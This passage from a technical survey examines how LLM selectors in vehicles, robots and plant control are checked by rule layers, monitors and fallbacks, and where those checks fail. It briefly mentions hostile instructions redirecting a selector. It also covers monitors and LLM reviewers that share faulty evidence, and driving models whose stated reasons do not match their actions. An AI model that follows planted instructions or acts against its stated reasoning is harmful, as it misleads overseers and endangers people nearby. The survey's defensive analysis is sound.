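*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a limit on what is lost when the distribution changes:

P(the correct action is in the set) ≥ 1 − α − D,

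where D is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. With α = 5% and D = 0.3, the guarantee drops from 95% to 65%, and at D = 1 nothing is left. Estimating D is impractical without knowing both distributions, and a single strange event says very little about the distribution it came from.

Some kinds of change are manageable. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage stays small if conditions drift slowly, or if plenty of data has arrived since a sudden change. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) use a generative model to produce synthetic traffic data for the current value of a quantity the system can observe, such as traffic density. The planner then uses that data to set its margins. This suits a road that is busier than usual, but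 not an unknown kind of object, because its appearance isn't a change in a quantity the system already measures.

Even without a shift, strict guarantees need a lot of data. The threshold exists only if the number of calibration cases is at least 1/α − 1, where α is the allowed error rate, so an error rate of one in a million requires 999,999 cases. With fewer, the set has to include every action and the robot always asks. At ordinary error rates, poor confidence estimates also make the sets so large that the robot asks too often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes this problem and reduces it by having the model first list what the person might have meant and how likely each meaning is.

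### When the model only has to beat a blind stop

The standard so far has been a low absolute failure rate. A defender of LLM selectors can argue that this is too demanding if the rule layer has already made every option safe. A wrong choice then wastes time or causes inconvenience, and the model only has to do better than the machine's default response, which is often to stop without diagnosing the problem.

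The reply greatly reduces the amount of evidence needed. Suppose blind stopping turns out badly in 20% of unfamiliar situations, for instance because the machine blocks an exit, and the model's choice turns out badly in 10%. A trial with about 200 situations for each method would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Researchers could run such a trial in simulation.

A fair comparison has to count unnecessary stops as well as accidents. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) applies the same standard to fallbacks in general, arguing that a system that stays safe only by stopping constantly is not useful. Its robots first brake, then try to back out, then plan again and finally call a person, and the paper treats the frequency of each step as a result to report alongside collisions. By this measure, the caution that Cui and colleagues found is a weakness,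 since a model that stops or calls for help whenever it is unsure is little better than a rule that always stops.

This reply holds only if the options really are safe. In *AutoAgent0*'s experiments they were not, since Opus 5 collided more often than a car that simply braked, even though software had checked the trajectories. Safety also depends on more than geometry. A roof full of people can be a reachable landing site, and the rule layer needs information about what is on the roof to exclude it. If that information comes from the same model that makes the choice, the reply still relies on the model's judgement, which it was meant to make unnecessary.

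The reply is also weakest where a better choice would matter most. A warehouse robot can usually stop, so a poor decision or the lack of a model does little harm. When the lorry is close behind, a good decision could save lives, but there may be no action that satisfies the rules, and then the model's judgement has to meet the absolute standard after all.

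## Errors that pass the checks

A rule layer stops an error only if a rule covers it and the data behind that rule are correct. In the running example, suppose the left lane appears empty and the selector proposes LANE_LEFT. The verifier simulates the lane change, finds no collision and accepts it. The move could still be a mistake because a police officer has closed the lane, a misaligned camera has given the wrong position for a vehicle, or the car will now miss the last exit it can reach on its battery.

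### A clear lane that an officer has closed

A *semantic hazard* is a danger that depends on what something is or means, not on geometry or speed alone. When an officer at the roadside raises an arm, no distance or speed changes, so the margin h and the result of every collision check stay the same.

A driverless car can avoid collisions and still drive where it must not, as Waymo's taxis did in autumn 2026. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes one car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade, and three that entered an active construction zone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, in a fleet of 4,488 vehicles, with no collisions or injuries. These counts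 do not give a rate without the distance driven, and they do not establish that a language model chose any of the manoeuvres.

Another rule is the obvious countermeasure, though it may not cover the next variant, as with the truck full of cones. Waymo had already tried corrections. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers an earlier recall, after cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and California's regulator noted that a later incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets, which removed the hazard by ending the freeway service.

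An LLM might recognise the officer. The safest way to use this is to let the model add restrictions, such as "treat the left lane as closed", but never remove any, so that a wrong answer usually only delays the car. This fails when the officer's instruction is more permissive than the ordinary rule. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that police sometimes need drivers to ignore posted laws, and Waymo's second recall in November concerned junctions under manual control. If an officer waves the car through a red light, a rule against crossing on red blocks the correct action. A designer could let the model suspend that one rule, at low speed and with all collision checks still active, but the model would then switch off a protection if it misread a gesture.

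### A description without the decisive fact

A selector that works from text or numbers can judge only what they contain. According to the review *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026), most systems pass each module's output to the next as if it were correct, without its uncertainty. The selector then receives the same phrase, "left lane clear", whether the camera had a good view or faced a low sun.

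Some descriptions leave out an entire type of information. RESPOND's grid contains risk values but no object types, so a cardboard box and a block of concrete can produce the same grid. Other descriptions distort information by rounding it. LeAD gives each road user's heading as one of eight directions, so the stated heading can be wrong by up to 22.5 degrees. A vehicle listed as driving parallel to the car at 10 m/s could be moving sideways at 3.8 m/s, fast enough to cross a 3.5 m lane in under a second.

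How often this happens depends on who or what writes the description. GPT-5, for example, left the decisive event out of most of its dashcam descriptions. Designers can add confidence values, mark areas the sensors cannot see, or send the image with the text. These measures help with gaps someone has anticipated. But if the description has no field for people at the roadside, a scene with an officer and a scene without one produce identical text, and no later check of that text can distinguish them.

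Hostile instructions can also redirect a selector towards harmful actions, as Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, discuss.

### One fault in both selector and checker

A verifier adds little protection if it depends on the same faulty measurement as the selector. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot whose camera mount shifts after a knock. An obstacle now appears farther from the planned path than it is. The planner chooses a route with too little clearance, and the collision monitor, which uses the same estimate, accepts it. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, so the robot can no longer correct the error.

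The backup can fail for the same reason. In the running example, the car is at the edge of the safe set when the object is 75 m away. If a fault makes the object appear 120 m away at that point, the rule layer would still allow FASTER, and the backup controller would start braking too late. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared failure of sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback.

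*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured this effect with a monitor that predicts collisions from the internal data of a neural driving planner. For the planner UniAD, the monitor caught 78.8% of collisions with objects the planner had detected, but only 17.5% of collisions with objects it had missed. The gap was smaller for a second planner and nearly absent for two others. A monitor that shares a planner's perception can therefore sometimes still work when the planner misses an object, since some information about the object may remain in the planner's data, but a designer has to measure how much.

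*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated shared errors among three LLM reviewers that receive faulty evidence and approve an action by majority vote.

| Reviewers | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% |
| Separate sources of evidence | 6.7% |

The researchers programmed the failures, so the figures illustrate the logic and do not estimate how often real models fail together. Separate evidence also increased disagreement between the reviewers from 25.8% to 90.8% of cases, and disagreement can serve as an alarm.

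For a vehicle, separate evidence means a second sensor with its own mount, power supply and software. This sensor must cover the right area and warn early enough for the vehicle to stop. Adding it also means deciding what the software should do when the two sensors disagree. The cautious choice is to trust whichever one reports danger, but then a false alarm from either sensor stops the vehicle.

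### Misunderstood actions and unreachable targets

When an object blocks the lane, a model may choose SLOWER as if it meant "brake for the object". In highway-env, SLOWER only lowers the target speed, so the car would still hit the object. A rule that requires SLOWER whenever something blocks the lane would accept this choice because it checks only the action's name, but a verifier that simulates what the controller does would detect the collision and reject it.

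Safety rules can also lose their meaning when they are translated into the physical constraints that safety filters need. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) lists this as a central difficulty for such filters. For example, "Don't spill the drink" might become a limit on how far the robot tilts the cup, but the robot could obey that limit and still spill the drink by braking hard.

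Designers can describe each action in the prompt by its effect ("the target speed falls by 5 m/s; the car does not stop") and show the model a simulated outcome. How much such descriptions help is unclear because none of the driving tests discussed so far counts this error separately. The descriptions also become wrong when the controlled system changes.

On packed snow, for example, the tyres might supply only 2 m/s² in any direction. Stopping from 30 m/s then takes 30²/(2 × 2) = 225 m, far more than the 120 m available. Moving 3.5 m sideways, with half the time spent accelerating left and half spent cancelling that motion, takes

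t = 2 × √(3.5/2) ≈ 2.6 s,

or about 79 m of road. The car can no longer stop in time but could still change lane, if the lane is free. A selector and a verifier that both assume dry brakes would agree on stopping, and the car would crash. Ma and colleagues make the general point that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, which limits what any one-off approval of an action can guarantee.

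The countermeasure is to update the plant model during operation and tell the selector which targets are out of reach. But grip is difficult to estimate until the car brakes or steers hard enough to test it. Other unreachable targets are easier to catch. Wagner and colleagues found that small robot models often returned the car's past path as its future one, an error software can catch by rejecting any path that lies behind the car.

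### Reasons that do not match the action

A selector may write that the car should yield to a pedestrian and then return IDLE. If IDLE causes no collision within the verifier's horizon, the verifier accepts the action despite the contradiction. Anyone who reads only the explanation will think the system understood the scene.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested models that write a reason and then output a path. They selected scenes in which the model had written that it would move left or right, and checked which side the path ended on.

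| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 scenes (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The measure may partly explain this, because a car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right can still end up on the right. The Alpamayo examples often describe such small moves, while AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended about 7 m apart. The researchers also found that rewriting the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed the path at most a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did, which the bend cannot easily explain.

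*CausalDriveBench* (2026) also found that reasons calling for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene led to nearly identical paths, as long as the model had images or the car's recent motion. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes between a hazard being present in a model's internal data and that hazard affecting the path at all.

These models produce a path rather than choosing an action from a menu, so the percentages do not apply to a selector that writes its reasons and then names a manoeuvre. Software can compare that selector's reasoning with its action and query the model again if they conflict, or execute the action named in the reasoning, as Wagner and colleagues did. Both methods ensure only that the action matches the reasoning, not that the reasoning is correct. For example, "The left lane is open, so LANE_LEFT" is consistent but wrong if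 an officer has closed the lane.

### Safe now, impossible later

Some commands are safe at every moment and still ruin the task. Suppose the car is electric and has 20 km of range left. The exit 1 km ahead leads to a charger 6 km from the car's present position, and the next charger is 24 km away. Define the mission margin as

m = remaining range − distance to the nearest charger that the car can still reach by road.

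Before the exit, m is 20 − 6 = 14 km. If the selector stays in the left lane to overtake and misses the exit, the car has 19 km of range and 23 km to go, so m is −4 km. The stopping margin h may never have fallen below zero, but the car will now run out of power on the motorway, where stopping may be dangerous. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports that gridlock disabled Waymo cars on 4 July 2026. This may be a similar case, since a car can use up its battery while standing safely in traffic.

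Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extend runtime assurance to such cases. Their monitor tracks the physical state x and a mission state z, which records the checkpoints passed, the position of restricted areas and the remaining fuel budget. They define two sets:

- S_p contains the physically safe states, with enough distance to other vehicles, time to collision and room on the road;
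- S_m contains the states from which the car can still pass every checkpoint, avoid the restricted areas and reach the goal within its budget.

The monitor predicts both states for H steps and accepts a command only if

(x̂_{t+k}, ẑ_{t+k}) ∈ S_p ∩ S_m for every k from 1 to H.

Otherwise the car keeps its lane and slows down. The horizon H does not have to reach the goal, because S_m already checks whether the rest of the mission remains possible. In the motorway example, a few predicted steps are enough if they show the car passing the exit.

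#### The experiment

Tsai and Hariri added missions to highway-env and deliberately corrupted the planner's commands. The faults made the car skip or delay a checkpoint, approach or enter a restricted area, or waste so much time that it could not finish. They tested each monitor on 108 faulty missions. Traffic varied across the missions, there were three checkpoint layouts, and the faults either persisted or partly cleared.

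| Monitor | Missions completed | Missions with a restricted-area violation | Fallbacks per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Physical safety, Simplex | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Physical safety, predicted | 48% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Physical safety, ORCA collision avoidance | 40% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Physical safety and mission, predicted | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

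The gain from 44% to 73% is well outside the margins of error, which are 8 to 9 points. As expected, the three purely physical monitors detected none of the mission faults, because they receive no information about checkpoints or budgets. The monitor with present-state mission rules detected 41% of the faults, but the system completed no more missions with it than with no monitor, presumably because it intervened after the damage was done.

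Looking further ahead helped the full monitor complete more missions, but with little gain beyond four steps. It completed 52% with a horizon of one step, 72% with four and 73% with eight. The one-step version flagged more infeasible situations (97%, compared with 75% for eight steps) and triggered three times as many fallbacks, so ranking the versions by number of alarms would have put it first even though it completed the fewest missions.

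On drives without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, with no clear trend across horizons. The completion rates on these drives are all multiples of one sixth, which is consistent with six drives per setting, so the effect of false rejections on completion remains uncertain.

In each of 30 failed missions with the full monitor, the fallback activated but did not save the mission, and detection was late or absent in nine. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback must be better able to recover, for instance by planning a new route. More worryingly, the car also broke a physical safety limit in 24 of the 30 failures, although the monitor checks physical safety. Keeping the lane and slowing down is a plausible reaction in traffic, but nobody had proved that it keeps the car in a safe set, as Simplex requires of a backup controller.

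The study injected faults into a rule-based planner without an LLM, so it shows what a mission-level check can catch but doesn't measure how often language models make such mistakes. The monitor also had exact information about the mission. A deployed monitor would have to estimate traffic delays and energy use, and cautious estimates would exclude some routes that would have worked.

### Failures caused by the rule layer

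#### Rejecting until the machine freezes

A selector may keep proposing an action that the verifier has rejected if the scene and the prompt stay the same, and the backup controller helps keep the scene the same by holding the machine still. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes two driverless taxis that stood at a traffic light for 50 minutes. The cause may have been something else, but the case shows how long a stationary car can block a road without breaking a collision rule.

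Telling the model why its proposal failed can break a loop of failed proposals, as the six-point gain in *AutoAgent0* suggests. A broader search can help too. When the robots in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* have to replan, the planner generates more candidates, samples more randomly and shortens the horizon it has to satisfy.

More attempts also give the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly accepts 2% of unsafe proposals and the model proposes only unsafe ones. If the errors are independent, the probability that it accepts an unsafe proposal within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%. A shorter horizon makes this worse, because the verifier doesn't check for dangers beyond it. Limiting the number of attempts is therefore useful for safety as well as convenience.

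#### A backup that is unsafe where it is used

Most backup controllers stop the machine, and engineers usually prove only that it can stop without hitting anything. But a car that stops on a railway crossing can be hit by a train. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car that got stuck on a crossing on 17 November 2026. With the gates down and the warning lights flashing, it reversed through a gate arm to get clear, and no train was reported to have hit it. Whatever caused the stop, a strict rule against driving through a lowered barrier would have kept the car on the tracks.

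The household-robot paper gives smaller examples. Braking abruptly can spill a hot drink, dropping an object can injure someone, and a walking robot that freezes may fall over. *Physical AI* suggests putting a carried mug down instead, but this requires a suitable surface within reach. A backup action therefore works only under certain conditions, and the rule layer must check them before the machine relies on it. At the crossing, the car should enter only if there is room for the whole car on the far side. Tsai and Hariri apply the same kind of forward check to missions.

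Small corrections can be unsafe as well. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared several responses to a robot carrying an object too close to battery terminals. Retreating preserved much more task success than holding still. The smallest possible corrections kept the object near the edge of the forbidden region, so they left considerably more hazard than retreating, and they brought no measurable gain in task success over it. A safety filter's minimal corrections likewise leave little room for error in the plant model.

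#### A clean record with a poor selector

A good rule layer can hide how poor a selector is. Tsai and Hariri also tested a driver trained by reinforcement learning as the source of commands, over 36 missions. On its own, the driver completed 28% of them. With the full monitor it completed 75%, the same as the rule-based planner with that monitor, so the monitored completion rates alone could not distinguish the two.

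Because the rule layer can miss harmful proposals, the rate of harm also depends on how often the selector makes them. Suppose one selector proposes a harmful action in 1 of 10 decisions and another in 1 of 1,000, and the rule layer misses 1% of harmful proposals. On average, the first system causes harm once in 1,000 decisions and the second once in 100,000. Over 300 decisions, the first still has a 74% chance of causing no harm.

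Operators can see the difference by logging the original proposals and counting corrections and fallbacks, but these records need interpretation. A high correction rate may mean that the selector is poor or that a rule is overcautious, and replaying a sample of rejected proposals in simulation can help show which. A low rate does not prove that the selector is good, because the rules do not correct errors they do not cover.

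### A proposal for three layers with stated assumptions

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can make an LLM agent safe. In their design, each layer has a contract to deliver a guarantee with some probability if an assumption holds. That guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. Their example is a care robot that visits residents' rooms.

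| Layer | When it checks | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before any observation of the world | Whether the plan is permitted | Rejects a visit during rest hours |
| Operational | After sensing, before moving | Whether the system is certified for this situation | Blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | During movement | Whether the motion is safe | Stops for a resident in the corridor |

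The argument for exactly three layers depends on when information becomes available. Permission should be settled before any irreversible action. Nobody can know the state of the corridor before the sensors observe it, or check the actual movement before it begins. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a design with fewer stages either omits one of these checks or performs all three inside a single component.

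The second alternative makes the claim hard to refute, because one program that checks at three different times counts as three layers. The argument shows that some checks have to wait for information, but it is less convincing on the need for separate components. Bensalem and colleagues do reasonably add that nobody can audit or measure a stage whose boundary is hidden. The scheme also suits a list of rooms better than a motorway, where the proposal to change lane already depends on the camera images.

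#### What the numbers say

Let p_U be the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, p_{O|U} the probability that the operational layer's guarantee holds if the first one does, and p_{F|OU} the same for the functional layer given both others. The probability that all three hold is

P(safe) = p_U × p_{O|U} × p_{F|OU} = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857.

Bensalem and colleagues chose these values for illustration. If failing sensors weaken the operational layer to 0.783, the result falls to 0.714. Even if the other two layers were perfect, the result would rise only to 0.783, the value of the weak layer.

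Another of their formulas needs correcting before use. It adds the probabilities that two layers fail together and presents the result, 0.830, as a lower bound on safety. That result is an upper bound by the standard inequalities of probability theory, and their calculation with all the overlaps gives 0.826. Using 0.830 as a certificate would overstate safety. Their valid lower bound, which needs only each layer's separate success rate, is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

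#### The weakest assumption

The main objection is that composed guarantees hold only if their underlying assumptions do. The user layer supports the operational layer, which supports the functional layer, but no layer guarantees that the sensors have captured the decisive fact. The operational layer always returns the same result for the same estimate of the world, so if the estimate omits the officer, the result will be wrong every time.

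Suppose perception captures the decisive fact in 90% of unusual scenes, and each of the three layers then succeeds with probability 0.999. The guarantee covers 0.9 × 0.999³ ≈ 89.7% of those scenes. Making all three layers perfect would raise that to 90%. The car may still be safe by luck in some of the remaining scenes.

Bensalem and colleagues accept much of this. In a classical contract, a false assumption voids the entire guarantee. They want guarantees that weaken gradually as reality departs from the assumption, but this requires measuring the distance between meanings, and no such measure exists yet for the plans an LLM writes. The probabilities are also hard to estimate because decisions depend on one another and models are updated, a problem for any measure of an LLM's reliability. The contracts also do not ensure that the machine is useful, since a layer that blocks every action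 satisfies them.

Given this objection, 0.857 or any figure like it cannot prove that the system is safe. Writing down the assumptions is still useful, because engineers can then monitor some of them. For example, the software can compare the car's measured deceleration with the 6 m/s² that the rules assume and widen its margins if the brakes are weaker, but there is no comparable test for an officer whom the sensors have missed.

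## What operators use and what official guidance allows

Real systems can be compared by what the model may decide and what its decision must pass through before it reaches the machine. Three systems have operated outside simulation: Waymo's driverless taxis, the Mercedes-Benz CLA with software from the chip maker NVIDIA, and NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars.

| System | What the learned part supplies | What checks it | Who can step in during the drive |
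|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxi | Hints about unusual scenes, and the car's trajectory | A separate validation layer in the car | Nobody at the wheel |
| Mercedes-Benz CLA | The driving itself | A parallel safety system of conventional design | The driver, who must supervise |
| Perseverance | Waypoints | A simulation and human planners | Nobody, because signals take too long |

As their makers describe them, none of the three uses a language model to pick manoeuvres from a fixed list, the method used in most of the driving experiments.

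### Waymo's taxis

Waymo has described its software in two blog posts, neither of which includes experiments that outsiders could repeat. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes two networks that interpret the scene. A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects and their properties. A slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data, handles rare and complex situations. Both feed a decoder that predicts how other road users will move and generates trajectories for the car.

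The post gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes may be clear, so a collision check would let the car drive past, but the vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls these signals "hints". It explains that vision-language models are too slow to control a car in real time and, by themselves, too poor at judging positions and distances. A hint is harder to check than a menu choice because a verifier can simulate LANE_LEFT and reject it, while a hint only influences a learned decoder, which may give it little weight. Neither post reports how often a hint changes the trajectory.

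A separate onboard layer then checks the trajectory. In its August post, Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", although its job is to enforce physical limits and traffic law. These descriptions are compatible because learned software can judge whether a trajectory will break a fixed limit. Checking a speed limit takes one comparison, but judging whether a path risks a collision requires forecasting what other vehicles will do. If a neural network makes that forecast, the check is only as reliable as the network. Waymo does not specify which parts of the layer are learned, so its description does not show that the layer has the verified decision module that Simplex switching requires.

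It is also unclear how independent the layer is. According to the 2025 account, the decoder that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. The driving software, the simulator that tests it and the "Critic" that looks for bad driving all derive from one foundation model. Waymo presents this as a strength because improving the shared model benefits all three, but a blind spot in that model could also affect all three. The August post warns that the driving software would be "grading its own homework" without a good Critic, and a Critic with the same blind spot would not prevent that.

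Waymo's record covers far more driving than any of the experiments. In December 2025 the company reported well over 100 million driverless miles, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. By August 2026 it had passed 200 million miles. These figures describe the complete system, mostly in ordinary traffic, and do not isolate the vision-language model's contribution.

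The August post gives another example of that model's purpose, which is to understand a police officer's hand signals at a collision. When a Waymo car tried to pass the highway patrol blockade that autumn, the repair needed would have depended on the cause. The model may have misread the scene or produced its output too late, or the decoder may have failed to use a correct hint.

### The Mercedes-Benz CLA

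NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software, which debuted in the CLA, as two systems running in parallel. An "end-to-end" neural system does the core driving, going from sensor data to driving without separate hand-designed stages. A "classical" system adds redundancy and guardrails, including rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking. The learned system therefore produces the car's motion directly, so the rules have to check that motion rather than a named manoeuvre.

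NVIDIA's Ali Kani adds, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, that the redundancy covers sensing and planning as well as execution. If the classical system perceives the road separately, it could catch an object that the neural system missed. That would be a major advantage over a checker that reuses the driver's measurements, but Kani gives no figures for how often the two systems fail together.

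He also cites the CLA's top safety rating for 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-testing body. The rating covers crash protection and assistance functions such as emergency braking. It is good evidence for those functions but does not measure judgement in unfamiliar situations.

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing its reasoning model, Alpamayo, with "independent safety checks". Kani says Alpamayo reasons through several possible actions and selects the safest. But Manalu and colleagues found that the Alpamayo models' paths ended on the side named in their reasoning only about half the time. The independent checks would therefore have to assess the path itself and ignore the model's explanation.

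In the CLA, the driver is a further layer. La Rocco reports in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (October 2026) that the system is at Level 2 on the car industry's scale of automation, so the driver must watch the road throughout. It launched in China and North America, and selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich were due to receive it at the end of 2026. On a test drive through central Berlin, the system handled manoeuvring lorries, cargo bikes and roadworks without the driver having to take over. During one right turn, it moved so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around the car.

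One press drive cannot establish a failure rate, but the cyclist example shows how a car can avoid a collision partly because someone else reacts. NVIDIA says the new Mercedes S-Class pairs the same systems. It calls the car's architecture ready for Level 4, at which a car drives without supervision under defined conditions. Without a supervising driver, the classical system would have to catch every error that the driver now catches.

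### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 m and 246 m along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls them the first AI-planned drives on another world. Human planners normally mark a route with waypoints no more than 100 m apart, and the rover receives the plan before it sets off.

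NASA JPL and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, a company description, together give the sequence:

1. Engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of rover driving.
2. Claude examined images from orbit and data on slopes, and identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised its own work, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.
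4. Engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables.
5. Human planners reviewed the route and made small changes.
6. The rover drove the route, and its own navigation software steered around obstacles between waypoints.

The human review added information as well as a second opinion. The planners had ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen. These showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the planners divided that part of the route more finely. A reviewer with only the orbital images might have approved the original plan.

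This case is much easier than driving on a road because there is more time. Claude finished planning before the rover started moving, so a slow answer would have lengthened the planning without reducing the safety margin. The rover then took two and a half hours to cover the 246 m, an average of less than 3 cm per second. The terrain also stays almost unchanged between planning and driving, and a rover can usually stop and wait.

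A signal to Mars can take about 20 minutes to arrive, so nobody can correct a rover's mistake as it happens. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Engineers therefore have good reason to do most of their checking before a drive.

The engineers estimate that Claude will halve route-planning time. The two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. The drives also tested the whole process, including the human changes, rather than Claude's unedited routes.

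### Advice to operators of industrial plant

Chemical plants often allow minutes for a decision. They have detailed written procedures, and piping and instrumentation diagrams that show how vessels, valves and sensors connect. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) uses such a diagram as a verifier. An LLM reads plant data and proposes actions but cannot carry them out. Deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, decides whether a proposal goes ahead.

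When the LLM proposes closing a valve, the software looks up the valve in the diagram and checks that it exists, that the control system can move it, and that the proposal is consistent with the position the valve takes when it fails. It also checks what the change would affect downstream and compares the proposal with a list of actions forbidden in that scenario.

Schall tested the design in five synthetic scenarios, three of them based on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since 1993. In 50 runs, the LLM proposed unsafe actions between 10% and 70% of the time, depending on the scenario. The software caught every invalid proposal in the categories it covered. It also caught all the covered faults in a separate test with 43 proposals written for the purpose.

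As with the shield for the four-legged robot, the perfect score confirms that the software applies its rules, but it doesn't show that the list of forbidden actions was complete. The layer that "only observes" also has influence, because the LLM determines which actions the software considers.

#### ADMITBench

An LLM can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend a dangerous response. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test the recommendation separately. The LLM must submit a structured record of its diagnosis, evidence, proposed action and fallback, and the record must then pass five gates. The table applies the gates to a reactor that has lost its cooling.

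| Gate | What it checks | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Whether the record is complete and consistent | The record refers to a valve that is not in the plant's data |
| T1 | Whether the evidence and plant state are valid | The diagnosis relies on a suspect flow sensor |
| T2 | Whether the model understands the hazard | The model overlooks the heat from the reaction |
| T3 | Whether authority and procedure permit the action | The model skips a mandatory step |
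| T4 | Whether the physical consequences are acceptable | The action comes after the reactor has crossed a safety limit |

A record that fails any gate gets no overall score, so an excellent diagnosis cannot make up for a forbidden action. Two further levels rank the passing records by usefulness and preserve the information needed for an audit.

What the model may do depends on the role the plant has given the system. At level A0, the model may only advise. At A1, it may propose limited corrections for a human to approve, and at A2 it may propose actions within a fixed operating range. Poor evidence can reduce this authority during an incident, but the model cannot increase it by reporting that the situation requires more.

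"Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid actions, so a model is not penalised for justified caution. In one test case, the model has to call for help because it lacks the authority to act. But a model that always escalates could also pass many gates, so the separate ranking for usefulness is necessary.

Release 0.1.0 covers only a stirred reactor and a distillation column. Misra and colleagues state that no result certifies a system as safe or permits its deployment. People write the rules for each plant, and if they left out a hazard, the test would not cover it either.

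### Traffic signals

In *Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026), an LLM adjusts the settings of a conventional traffic signal controller after an incident, and the controller decides when the light changes. If roadworks close a lane, for example, the LLM should set that lane's weight to zero so that the controller stops giving green time to an empty lane. The controller still enforces a minimum green of 15 seconds, a maximum green of 45 seconds and a yellow of 3 seconds.

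The simulation covered one large junction and used two LLMs from 2024, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, and two conventional controllers. The conventional controllers were model predictive control (MPC) and max-pressure, which favours the directions where queues have built up most. The table gives the average delay per vehicle. The last column shows the results when the LLM also had access to information about three past accidents and three past cases of roadworks.

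| Incident, controller and traffic | No LLM | LLM alone | LLM with past incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, max-pressure, heavy | 306 s | 263 s | 232 s |
| Accident, MPC, heavy | 216 s | 190 s | 185 s |
| Roadworks, max-pressure, heavy | 140 s | 139 s | 135 s |
| Roadworks, MPC, moderate | 55 s | 55–60 s | 49 s |

The LLM helped a great deal after an accident that blocked a whole approach. For roadworks it made little difference on its own, and in moderate traffic GPT-4o slightly worsened the MPC's performance. With access to the past incidents, both models produced identical results, which suggests the stored cases largely determined the answer.

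Wei and colleagues also tested incidents for which the system had no stored case. In one, elderly pedestrians crossed at 0.7 m/s, while the normal timing was based on 1.3 m/s. When the system, using DeepSeek-V3 and max-pressure, first handled this problem, 84% of the pedestrians finished crossing during the green phase. An LLM then criticised the system's answer, and the software stored the criticism. The second time, 99% finished.

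The second result shows that the system can learn from feedback, but it has had no feedback on an unforeseen situation when it first encounters one. The limits on green time did not protect the remaining 16%, because a phase can be within the limits and still be too short for a slow walker.

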